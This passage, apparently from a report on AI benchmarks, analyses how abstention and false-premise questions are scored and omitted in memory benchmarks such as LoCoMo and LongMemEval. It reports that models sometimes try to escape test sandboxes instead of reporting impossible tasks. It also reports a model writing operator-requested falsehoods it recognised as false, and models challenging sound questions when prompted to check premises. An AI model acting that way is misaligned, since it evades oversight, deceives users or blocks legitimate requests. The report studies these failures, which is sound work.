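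This affects the overall ranking in an index of nine evaluations described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. In the example, the 30 new right answers add 0.10 points for accuracy but take away 0.14 for the hallucination rate, so the model's total falls. The index does give abstention some weight, which few of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey did. Replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly would keep that benefit without lowering a model's score when it learns more right answers.

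### Lacking an answer and facing a faulty question

All these scores treat abstention as a response to uncertainty about the answer. A system that has forgotten the niece's cake needs a better memory, but one asked about the uncle's party needs to tell the user that the question doesn't match the record. Under a penalty score, "I don't know" earns 0 in both cases, and a helpful correction of the premise about the party also earns 0.

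Evaluators sometimes cover both reasons for abstaining in a single instruction. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* told the model that some questions might have no correct option and that it should abstain if it didn't see a clearly correct one. A model that abstained might have been unsure of the answer or concluded that none of the options was right.

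In principle, one probability is enough for deciding whether to answer. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, and a the chance that the system's answer is right if the question is answerable. The overall chance of being right is

p = (1 − u) × a

A system might be 90% sure about the cake if there was a party (a = 0.9), but see a 20% chance that there wasn't one (u = 0.2). Then p is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it should abstain at t = 0.75. If its confidence reflects a but ignores u, it will answer, because 0.9 is above t.

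LongMemEval's overall score creates a different incentive, because it awards a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question and doesn't penalize errors. On average, a system gains by abstaining only when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the system's answer is to be right. If 6% of the questions are unanswerable and the system can't distinguish them from the rest, it scores higher on average by giving any answer that has more than a 6% chance of being right.

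#### Wagner's test of the two kinds of uncertainty

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, examined whether ordinary confidence reflects both kinds of uncertainty. The study used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model answered up to 300 questions from SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner then divided the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

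For each question, Wagner recorded the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, which is the usual measure of confidence. He also recorded the model's hidden state, the network's internal values after it processes the question and before it generates an answer. He trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each kind of data to predict whether the question was answerable. The results are AUROC values, which give the chance that the classifier ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

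Probes on answer confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and larger models did no better than small ones. Probes on the hidden state scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The averages for Gemma show the difference more directly, on a standardised scale:

| Type of question | Answer confidence | Answerability score from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
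| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Low confidence suggests that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't separate a gap in the model's knowledge from a question with no answer. Wagner's probe separates the two using the model's hidden state. He trained it to group all answerable questions together, but when he left the wrongly answered ones out of the training, the probe still placed them with the correctly answered ones, so the training grouping alone doesn't explain the result.

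The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are inflated, however, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of each question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, Yu and colleagues' set of Reddit questions, where the sound questions and those with false presuppositions come from the same forum. There the word-based classifier scored only 0.59. Probes on the hidden state scored 0.69 to 0.73, or up to 0.78 with a simpler method, while answer confidence was close to chance at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise gave 0.67 at best. The hidden state therefore holds some information about false premises that the models don't use when they answer, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

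#### Telling a model to check the premise

Wagner also tested the obvious remedy of telling the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. He gave 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and counted how often it explicitly challenged the premise.

| Policy | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
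| Always add the instruction | 74% | 57% |
| Add it to a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| Add it to the 35% that the probe finds most suspicious | 42% | 14% |

The instruction mostly made the model object more often. In one case, the model's response to a user included the false claim that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

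Using the probe to decide when to add the instruction made the challenges more selective, but the model also challenged far fewer false premises. Llama's precision, by the usual definition (the share of challenges that are justified), rose from 56% to 75%, though Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision. At CREPE's natural rate of about one false premise in four questions, it would rise from about 30% to 50%.

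A model can also challenge a false-premise question but misidentify the mistake. With the instruction always on, an automatic check confirmed correct challenges on only 47% of the false-premise questions for Llama and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator who adds premise corrections to a penalty score should therefore give points only for correct ones and count a challenge to a sound question as an error, so that a model can't raise its score by objecting to everything.

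#### Two thresholds in place of one

Wagner's alternative is to answer only if both the answerability score and the answer confidence are high enough. He set separate limits on how often a model could answer unanswerable questions (15%) and give wrong answers to answerable ones (50%). The test with Llama included only 16 correct answers. The two-threshold rule met both limits and kept 12 of them (75%), while a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 (31%). A single score that combined both signals kept 13, which suggests that the benefit comes from adding the answerability score, whether or not the thresholds are separate.

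All five models are small, and larger ones may judge their own questions better. The method also requires access to a model's hidden state, which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually lack. They can still distinguish the two kinds of error by applying the penalty to the answerable questions and reporting results on the unanswerable ones separately. If LongMemEval pooled all 500 questions under a penalty of 3 points per error, five invented answers about events the user never mentioned would subtract 15 points, the same as five misremembered dates.

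## How current models do on false-premise questions

The evidence mostly suggests that accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't reliably predict how well a system handles false premises. When developers leave false-premise questions out of their published scores, readers therefore can't confidently infer the missing result from the headline score. Models that know more tend to catch more false premises, but the correlation is weak. Training can also raise a model's abstention rate on one kind of unanswerable question by nearly 40 percentage points while its accuracy falls by only three or four.

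### Size and accuracy in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built most of AbstentionBench from existing datasets. They made three more from standard maths and science tests by deleting each problem's background and leaving only the final question. The false-premise questions come from sources such as FalseQA, CoCoNot and QAQA (questions with questionable assumptions). They tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models with between 7 billion and 405 billion parameters.

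GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average recall, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to the large commercial models. Recall also depended heavily on the type of question, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on medical questions that left out details about the patient. o1 did better than GPT-4o on the false-premise questions from QAQA and CoCoNot but not on the benchmark as a whole, so even a model's average abstention score is a poor guide to how it handles false-premise questions.

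To isolate the effect of size, the team compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The fifty-fold increase made almost no difference to average recall. More accurate models also abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but they were worse at abstaining on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced the commercial ones. Their scores no longer show how well the best systems perform, but later tests allow the same comparison between accuracy and abstention.

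### False premises and stale facts in later models

Pan and colleagues ran part of AbstentionBench on three later commercial models and on a small Llama model they had trained to abstain. The table shows results for two of the datasets. Recall covers false-premise questions on QAQA and questions with outdated answers on FreshQA.

| Model | QAQA accuracy | QAQA recall | FreshQA accuracy | FreshQA recall |
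|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 59.3% | 70.5% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 55.6% | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 43.5% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% |

On QAQA, the four models rank in the same order on accuracy and on recall of false premises. This makes sense, because a model can flag a question about winged leopards only if it has learned that leopards have no wings. But the relationship isn't strong. Gemini 3 is 35 points more accurate than the small Llama model, but its recall is only 15 points higher. With about 54 false-premise questions, the Wilson interval for recall is 53% to 78% for Gemini 3 and 42% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even their order is uncertain.

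On FreshQA, the two most accurate models have by far the lowest recall. The labels may partly explain this. Kirichenko and colleagues treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest training cut-off among their models. Unless Pan and colleagues updated the labels, Gemini 3's newer training data may include answers to some of the questions labeled unanswerable.

General knowledge should help even less in a test of chat memory, because a model can't use it to work out whether a user baked anything for an uncle's party.

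Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, also suggest that factual accuracy and the ability to reject false premises are loosely linked. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on a test of rejecting false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On a set of hard factual questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and Opus 4.6 about 41%. Mythos Preview therefore scored about 19 points higher than Opus 4.6 on factual accuracy but only four points higher on false premises. Anthropic had made the false-premise test harder, so these scores aren't comparable with those in its earlier system cards.

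The same card includes two 500-prompt tests of requests that assume something untrue about the conversation itself. In one, the user asks for something, such as a database query, that needs a tool the model doesn't have. In the other, the user refers to a missing attachment or leaves a placeholder unfilled.

On the prompts about missing tools, Mythos Preview avoided making anything up 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for Haiku 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6, which is larger and more knowledgeable than Haiku. Earlier models often invented both the command and its output. Ranking the Claude models by factual accuracy would put Haiku 4.5 below Opus 4.6, the reverse of their order on these prompts.

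### What BullshitBench measures

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense, so the problem goes beyond a single mistaken fact. Three language models grade every response. Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, reports results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Across these configurations, the share of responses with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

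| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Some of the best models can therefore now recognise faulty questions, but general ability doesn't explain which models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both among the leading models of early 2026, yet one pushed back almost twice as often as the other. Larger models did better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Arena concludes that detecting nonsense is a trainable ability and doesn't simply emerge with size. That seems reasonable, although Arena didn't examine how any of the developers trained their models.

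A newer model can also score lower. In May 2026 the benchmark's own page, *BullshitBench v2*, listed GPT-5.5's chat version with 34 clear pushbacks, 39 partial challenges and 27 cases of accepted nonsense. The chat version is a different variant from GPT-5.4 and ran at its default setting, so the drop from GPT-5.4's 48% isn't a clean comparison between generations. GPT-5.5 chat scores 34% if only clear pushbacks count, but it noticed at least some problem in 73% of the questions.

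*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent critique, mainly argues that the benchmark mixes detecting nonsense with a style of response. A model that names the problem and then tries to help anyway scores below one that declines to engage. As evidence, the critique reports that a model's score is closely correlated with how often its grades match those of a top scorer (r = 0.965 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). This is weak evidence because the scoring almost guarantees the correlation. If the leader pushes back on about 91 of 100 questions, agreeing with the leader is nearly the same as pushing back. The distinction between detection and style is still sound, and the counts of partial challenges support it better.

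Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three judges, so it grades its own responses. This is unlikely to explain its 43-point lead over GPT-5.4, since two models from other developers also grade every response. The judges agree on the outcome about 80% of the time, and their disagreements matter more when models are a few points apart.

A more serious limit is that all 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Adding a sensible version of each question would show whether the leading models can distinguish nonsense questions from sensible ones.

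### Reasoning models that notice the problem and answer anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models handled faulty questions worse than the ordinary models on which they were based. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The result is unexpected because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, which should give them more opportunity to notice that something is missing.

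The reasoning models' abstention was 24% worse on average. It fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had made s1 more accurate. The team also varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its accuracy on the maths sets, but abstention stayed flat on one and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of o1 gave mixed results.

Another experiment compared copies of Tülu 3, a family of open models, published after each stage of training. Training on sample responses and then on preferences between responses mostly improved accuracy and abstention, though not abstention on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for right answers teaches models to commit to an answer; scoring benchmarks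 by accuracy creates the same incentive.

A model's reasoning often shows that it has noticed the problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The question states that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but leaves out the initial rate. A typical reasoning model soon notices that the rate is missing, then assumes one, works through many cases and gives an exact price. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise in its reasoning, it still answered more than 40% of the time.

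A model can therefore detect that a question is faulty and still fail to act on it. This fits Wagner's finding that a model's hidden state holds information about false premises that the model doesn't use in its answer. A test of knowledge can miss this failure because the model already has the information it needs to abstain.

Arena found that extended reasoning made nonsense detection worse for most model families, but not for Anthropic's. The 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025, so it shouldn't be applied to today's leading models without a new test.

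### Training on a single unanswerable question

Li and Gu then tried to make models act on the problems that they had noticed. They trained three Qwen3 models on nothing but the payphone question, using this procedure:

1. The model responds to the question 32 times without any special instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the same model receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and to abstain if it isn't. The researchers compare the two models' probabilities for each next token of the responses.
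3. They adjust the trained model to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.
4. They repeat this ten times, then test the trained model without the instruction.

The test set had 744 questions from maths, history and graduate-level science. The published percentages are consistent with 404 unanswerable questions, all of which have information missing, and 340 answerable ones.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions, before → after | Right on answerable questions, before → after |
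|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% → 64.1% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Before training, the two larger models were more accurate than the smallest one but abstained slightly less. Training changed abstention far more than accuracy. After training, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on about 158 more questions and correctly answered about 12 fewer. It also abstained on 11 of the answerable questions (3.2%), up from none.

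Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of questions. On a benchmark with LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable and 470 answerable questions, the same rate changes would add about 12 correct abstentions and lose about 16 right answers. The headline score would fall by roughly one point, even though the model had become much better at declining unanswerable questions.

Two comparisons suggest that abstention improved because the training questions lacked information, not because the model got extra practice at maths. When Li and Gu restored the initial rate and trained Qwen3-4B on this answerable version, it abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, no better than before. When they trained it on short questions that lacked information but contained no maths, it abstained on an average of 76.7%. Giving the untrained model the instruction during the test raised abstention to 74.8%, so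 much of the improvement was possible without training.

The choice of training question is harder to judge. Li and Gu propose a score for picking good examples, based on how much the model's outputs differ from those of its instructed copy at the start. Six training questions from the top, middle and bottom of that scale gave results in the predicted order. But the payphone question beat all six despite ranking only 541st of 599. Either the score leaves out something important or the payphone question was a lucky choice, and repeating the method with another question would probably give a smaller gain.

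The study also doesn't show whether the training helps with false premises, because its test questions lack information but don't assert anything untrue. The question about the uncle's party is fairly similar to those test questions, since the history doesn't mention the party. A question that gives the user the wrong job title is a different task, because the model has to compare the title with the record and point out the conflict.

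### Rewarding abstention according to difficulty

The study of QAQA and FreshQA by Pan and colleagues was mainly about a different training method, TIAR, which uses reinforcement learning. All 656 training questions have answers, but the model does not know many of those answers. The model responds to each question eight times, and a judge gives each response 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

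These are the points of a penalty score with a threshold of 50%, and an earlier method, TruthRL, uses them unchanged. Pan and colleagues add a further adjustment for abstentions. If p is the share of the attempted answers that were right, the adjustment is

1 − 2p

Each abstention gets a bonus of 1 when every attempt is wrong, no adjustment when half are right, and a penalty of 1 when all are right. The model should therefore learn to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

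On QAQA's false premises, this made almost no difference to the Llama model. Its recall was 46.7% with either method, and its accuracy was 48.4% with TIAR and 50.5% with TruthRL. For Qwen3-8B, TIAR had slightly higher recall (89.5% vs. 87.7%) but lower accuracy (81.8% vs. 84.6%). Pan and colleagues don't report the models' scores before training, so readers can compare the two methods but can't tell how much abstention rose.

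The TIAR paper describes TIAR as the best method in five of the six kinds of case. In its main results, which use one dataset for each kind, this is true only if ties count as wins and a win on either model is enough. For Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 sets of questions, about what chance would produce. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little. The same small Llama model was the judge in training and graded the tests, so the models may have partly learned how to satisfy that judge.

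The starting model mattered much more than the training method. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size and went through the same training, but their recall on false premises differed by 43 points. After training, Qwen3-8B also had higher recall than Gemini 3, a more capable model overall, which scored 66.7% on a smaller sample of QAQA.

Along with that recall, Qwen3-8B had many wrong abstentions, which brought its precision down to 71.8%. If the full dataset has the same mix of questions as the smaller sample, the judge counted the model as abstaining on about 40% of the sound questions. Here too, some of these were probably right answers with caveats.

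These false-premise results depend on whether a model knows the relevant facts, and none of the training questions was chosen for having a false premise. A direct test of training for false-premise questions would use pairs like those in FalseQA, where a small change makes the premise true, and would report results on both versions before and after training.

### System cards since June 2026

A developer's system card would be the natural place to look for a current figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, has a separate section on false premises. Its next three system cards, also from 2026, have no section with that heading. They cover Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and, in a single card published on 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

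All three do include a section on factual hallucinations. The cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 use AA-Omniscience for this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. AA-Omniscience can't replace a false-premise test, but these results are further evidence that abstention doesn't necessarily improve with knowledge.

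Two other tests in the Opus 5 card come closer to testing false premises, using practical tasks. In one, Claude has to analyse a dataset with existing code, and either the data contain a planted flaw or the code handles them badly. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all identified the problem every time. In the other, a colleague supplies a command that wouldn't have worked and asks for something similar. The right response is to check the documentation before running anything, and Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. Recent models can evidently question a false assumption when the evidence is in a file they can inspect. Because scores are at or near the maximum, these tests no longer separate the best models.

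Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Anthropic found that the model was more likely than its recent predecessors to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system's operator instructed it to. Its reasoning identified the claims as false but rated them low in harm, and it wrote them anyway. Unlike a user's honest mistake, these instructions put pressure on the model, but here too it detected the falsehood and didn't challenge it.

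When a model can act on a computer, going along with a false assumption can do more harm than producing a wrong sentence. Some of Anthropic's test tasks are impossible unless the model breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. The right response is to report that the task can't be done, but models have sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox instead. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach outside resources about as often as Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5.

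These results don't include a false-premise rate for Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, which lead on different AA-Omniscience measures. For the GPT-6 family, the closest substitute is Yang and Wang's set of engineering problems. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol tied on the impossible beam designs and differed only on the valid problems.

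## How the category drops out of published scores

Many published results for LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't include an abstention rate. Developers usually leave LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions out of the total. They usually count LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions, but under other categories, because the data file labels them that way. Retrieval scores, which measure only whether the system found the right passages, normally skip those 30 questions.

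### LoCoMo without its adversarial questions

LoCoMo numbers its categories from 1 to 5:

| Category | What the questions need | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multi-hop | Combining facts from several sessions | 282 |
| 2. Temporal | Working out dates and order | 321 |
| 3. Open-domain | Adding outside knowledge to the conversation | 96 |
| 4. Single-hop | Recalling one fact | 841 |
| 5. Adversarial | Declining, or rejecting the premise | 446 |

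Most published scores cover only the 1,540 questions in categories 1 to 4. CortexDB introduces LoCoMo as a benchmark of 1,540 questions in four "answerable categories" and mentions a fifth only in its detailed results. Memori's *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments*, which describes a test of another memory system, states that the company excluded the adversarial category to allow a fair comparison with other published results.

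The practice spreads through shared software. *MemForest* reports that Mem0's public evaluation program is set to run categories 1 to 4, and that the program for EverMemOS, a rival memory system, filters out category 5. A developer who runs either program unchanged gets a score that excludes abstention questions.

Some papers also leave the category out because earlier papers did. *MemoryTax* (2026), which compares seven memory methods on one LoCoMo conversation, omits the adversarial questions "as in Mem0's evaluation". *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) tests methods running on GPT-6 Luna, a current model, on the same 1,540 questions. *HEAMS* (2026), short for "Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems", also excludes category 5. *From Memory Hits to Answerable Evidence* (2026) describes the LoCoMo evaluation as containing 1,540 questions, which readers could easily mistake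 for the whole benchmark.

The number of questions doesn't always show what a score covers. The company's paper, *Memori* (2026), lists 830 single-hop and 445 adversarial (category 5) questions, which leaves 1,529 in the other categories. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of compressed memories, removes questions about images, then excludes the remaining 434 adversarial questions and bases its main score on the other 1,501.

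*SGMem* (2025) is harder to explain. It reports drawing 500 questions at random from all 1,986 in LoCoMo, but lists none from category 5, where a random sample would have about 112. It lists 156 single-hop, 133 multi-hop, 133 temporal and 78 open-domain questions, which are exactly LongMemEval's counts for single-session (three types combined), multi-session, temporal and knowledge-update questions. The sample it describes is therefore not random. The researchers may have built it to match LongMemEval, or they may have copied the wrong numbers.

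### What the missing category does to a score

If A is a system's score on the 1,540 questions and C its score on category 5, its score on the full benchmark is

(1,540 × A + 446 × C) / 1,986 = 0.775 × A + 0.225 × C

Including category 5 therefore lowers a system's total if it does worse on those questions than on the rest, and raises it if it does better. Two developers have published enough figures to show one case of each.

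CortexDB's headline LoCoMo score is 86.9%, or 1,339 of 1,540. Near the end of the same page, under "Threats to validity", the company adds that including category 5 gives 81.2%. It doesn't give the category's own score, but a reader can work it out:

1. A score of 81.2% on 1,986 questions means 1,612 or 1,613 correct responses, allowing for rounding.
2. Subtracting the 1,339 correct responses in the other categories leaves 273 or 274.
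3. Dividing by 446 gives about 61%.

If the company added category 5 to the same run, the system failed about 172 of the 446 category 5 questions, nearly as many as the 201 it failed in the other four categories combined.

Leaving a category out of the headline score can also keep developers from making it a priority to fix. CortexDB names open-domain questions as its lowest category, at 64.6%, and makes them the main target for its next version. Category 5 is probably lower still, by about three points, though a gap that small could be due to chance because there are only 96 open-domain questions. But the system failed only 34 open-domain questions, about a fifth as many as it failed in category 5.

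Hebb Mind, another memory system, has the opposite pattern. Hebb Mind's developers publish all three figures:

| Questions | CortexDB | Hebb Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Categories 1 to 4 (1,540) | 86.9% | 73.8% |
| Category 5 (446) | about 61% (derived) | 88.3% |
| All five (1,986) | 81.2% | 77.0% |

CortexDB leads by 13.1 points on the 1,540 questions but by only 4.2 on the full benchmark, which shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of questions. The table can't establish which system is better, because the two developers used different answering models and judges.

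Hebb Mind's developers acknowledge that category 5 raises their overall score and recommend using the 73.8% for comparisons with Mem0. The published breakdown doesn't count wrong abstentions, so some of the 88.3% may reflect a general tendency to abstain.

#### When the category decides the ranking

*Route to Remember* (2026) scores all five categories, testing the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,586 LoCoMo questions. It compares ordinary text memory, which scored 46.4% overall, with a method that trains the conversation into the model's weights, which scored 46.9%. Every method failed on the adversarial questions until the researchers added a step that checks a draft answer and rewrites it if necessary. The version with this step scored 73.1% on adversarial questions and 60.4% overall, the best result.

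If about 22% of those 1,586 questions are adversarial, as in the full benchmark, raising the score on the adversarial questions from zero to 73.1% would add about 16 points to the total. The version with the checking step led by only 13.5 points, so these questions could account for its whole lead. The improvement might not have shown up at all on the usual 1,540-question test.

*MemForest* follows the public programs in leaving category 5 out of its main results, but reports it in an appendix. MemoryOS, a competing system, scored highest in that category with all three language models used. MemForest did about as well as the other retrieval-based systems, with no consistent advantage. Publishing a category in which a competitor wins is unusual, and it lets readers choose a system that suits their needs.

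*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for healthcare assistants, also includes all five categories when it uses LoCoMo, because it follows the original paper's procedure. But its final result is an average over all questions, which doesn't show how the systems did on category 5.

#### Checking what a total covers

A reader can sometimes confirm that a category is missing by recomputing the total. Memori's comparison table gives Mem0 an overall score of 62.47% and category scores of 62.41%, 57.32%, 44.79% and 66.47%. In LoCoMo's category order, these correspond to 176 of 282, 184 of 321, 43 of 96 and 559 of 841. They add up to 962 of 1,540, or 62.47%, so the total includes no adversarial questions. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Zep (1,218 correct) and LangMem, another memory system (1,202 correct).

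However, the calculation works only if the scores are in that order, and the headings in Memori's table are in a different order (single-hop, multi-hop, open-domain, temporal). Under those headings, most of the rivals' percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, and their totals come out wrong. Memori's own scores do fit the headings, so the rivals' rows are almost certainly mislabelled.

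The mislabelling affects Memori's claim that it leads in multi-hop reasoning, where it scores 72.7%. When the table is read in the right order, Zep scores 79.4% and LangMem 74.5% on those questions.

### Zep's corrected score

Mem0's paper gave Zep, which also sells a memory system, a LoCoMo score of 65.99%. Zep responded in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, arguing that Mem0 had set up Zep's system incorrectly and publishing a higher score from its own test. In a notice now at the top of the post, Zep says it "erred in how we calculated" that score and that the correct result is 75.14%. Zep also explains in the post that it left out category 5 because the ground-truth answers were missing.

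Zep's notice omits the original score and the nature of the mistake. Hebb Mind's developers report that Zep first claimed 84% and that a separate audit reduced this to 58.44%. Category 5 is a likely cause, since a developer could easily miscount questions that are in the data file but not in the official total.

The simplest version of that explanation doesn't fit the figures. If Zep had calculated both scores from the same responses and included category 5 in the ordinary way, even a perfect 446 of 446 would have raised 75.14% only to 80.7%, which is short of the 84%.

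Zep could have reached 84% by mistakenly adding its correct category 5 responses to the numerator while leaving the denominator at 1,540. That would have taken about 136 correct responses starting from 75.14%, or about 394 starting from the audit's 58.44%. Both are possible, since category 5 has 446 questions, but an unrelated error could have raised the score just as much. Neither Zep's post nor Hebb Mind's account gives a cause, so it isn't established whether category 5 was responsible.

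Correcting the error didn't settle how well Zep does on LoCoMo. The published scores now include:

| Where the score comes from | Zep's LoCoMo score |
|---|---|
| Audit reported by Hebb Mind | 58.44% |
| Mem0's paper, as quoted by Zep | 65.99% |
| Zep's corrected post | 75.14% |
| Memori's comparison | 79.09% |
| Later note on Zep's post | 80% |
| Zep's current evaluation advice | 94.7% |

Differences in system version, answering model and settings probably explain much of this range. The 75.14% and 79.09% scores cover only categories 1 to 4. If Zep's latest figure of 94.7% also covers only those categories, Zep's score on all 1,986 questions could be anywhere from 73.4%, if it failed every adversarial question, to 95.9%, if it got them all right.

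### LongMemEval's abstention questions under other headings

LongMemEval's abstention questions usually count toward the total score but aren't reported separately in the breakdown. In the data file, Wu and colleagues give every question one of six types: three for facts from a single session, and one each for multi-session, knowledge-update and temporal questions. Abstention has no type of its own. An abstention question keeps the type of the question it was adapted from, and only the "_abs" at the end of its identifier distinguishes it.

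A program that groups results by type therefore produces a table with six rows and no abstention rate. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes this approach, using the "official question type field" for its categories and all 500 questions for its overall score. The omission can be unintentional. Evaluation software can have the same gap. EvalScope's version of LongMemEval marks whether each question is an abstention question but lists accuracy as its only metric.

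*MemFit* (2026), a paper on an efficient memory system, reports how many of the 30 questions belong to each type. The next table combines these counts with CortexDB's results, which total 469 of 500, or 93.8%.

| Question type | Questions | Abstention questions among them | CortexDB's errors | Most errors that could be on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session, said by the user | 70 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
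| Single-session, said by the assistant | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-session, preference | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Knowledge update | 78 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 500 | 30 | 31 | 23 |

The system declined all 30 abstention questions if none of its 31 errors were on them, and only seven if as many as possible were. Even this fairly detailed breakdown therefore shows only that the abstention rate is between 23% and 100%.

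supermemory (2026), a report on a memory engine of the same name, lists abstention as one of the five abilities that LongMemEval tests. Its results tables then show the six question types, with no row for abstention. When the system used GPT-5 to write answers, its category scores correspond to 423 correct responses out of 500, and with Gemini 3 Pro they correspond to 426. The abstention questions are evidently in these totals, but they could account for anything from none of the errors to about 25 of them.

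#### Errors under the wrong heading

Merging also makes the other rows harder to interpret. Hindsight files the question about the Software Engineer Manager under knowledge update, so its silent correction of the job title counted as a failure to keep up with changing facts. A developer who saw a low knowledge-update score might work on storing newer facts rather than on flagging false premises.

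A correct abstention can also raise the score for a different ability. Hindsight files the question about the iPad case under multi-session reasoning. The system replied that it had no record of the case, then described a laptop backpack that had taken five days to arrive. The reply counted as a success at multi-session reasoning, although the system didn't have to combine facts from different sessions to see that the case was missing from its records.

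#### Recovering the hidden result

Graphonomous publishes results from the same run in two tables, one by ability, which has a row for abstention, and one by question type, which has no such row. The second table is headed "Seven question types" but lists six. Question counts in corresponding rows differ by 6, 12, 6 and 6, which matches *MemFit*'s distribution.

The two tables also make it possible to work out where the system failed. The 133 temporal questions, including six on abstention, average 87.6%. The 127 without them average 87.8%. The six abstention questions must therefore average

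(133 × 87.6 − 127 × 87.8) / 6 = about 83%

That is five out of six. The same calculation gives about 100% for every other type of abstention question, so the one question missed, out of 30, was adapted from a temporal question.

This calculation requires both tables. A reader with only the type table would see a temporal score 0.2 points lower than it would be without the abstention questions, and could not tell why. Merging changes Graphonomous's multi-session score more, from 89.7% without the 12 abstention questions to 90.6% with them, which makes the system look slightly better at combining information from several chats than it is.

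#### Results that keep abstention apart

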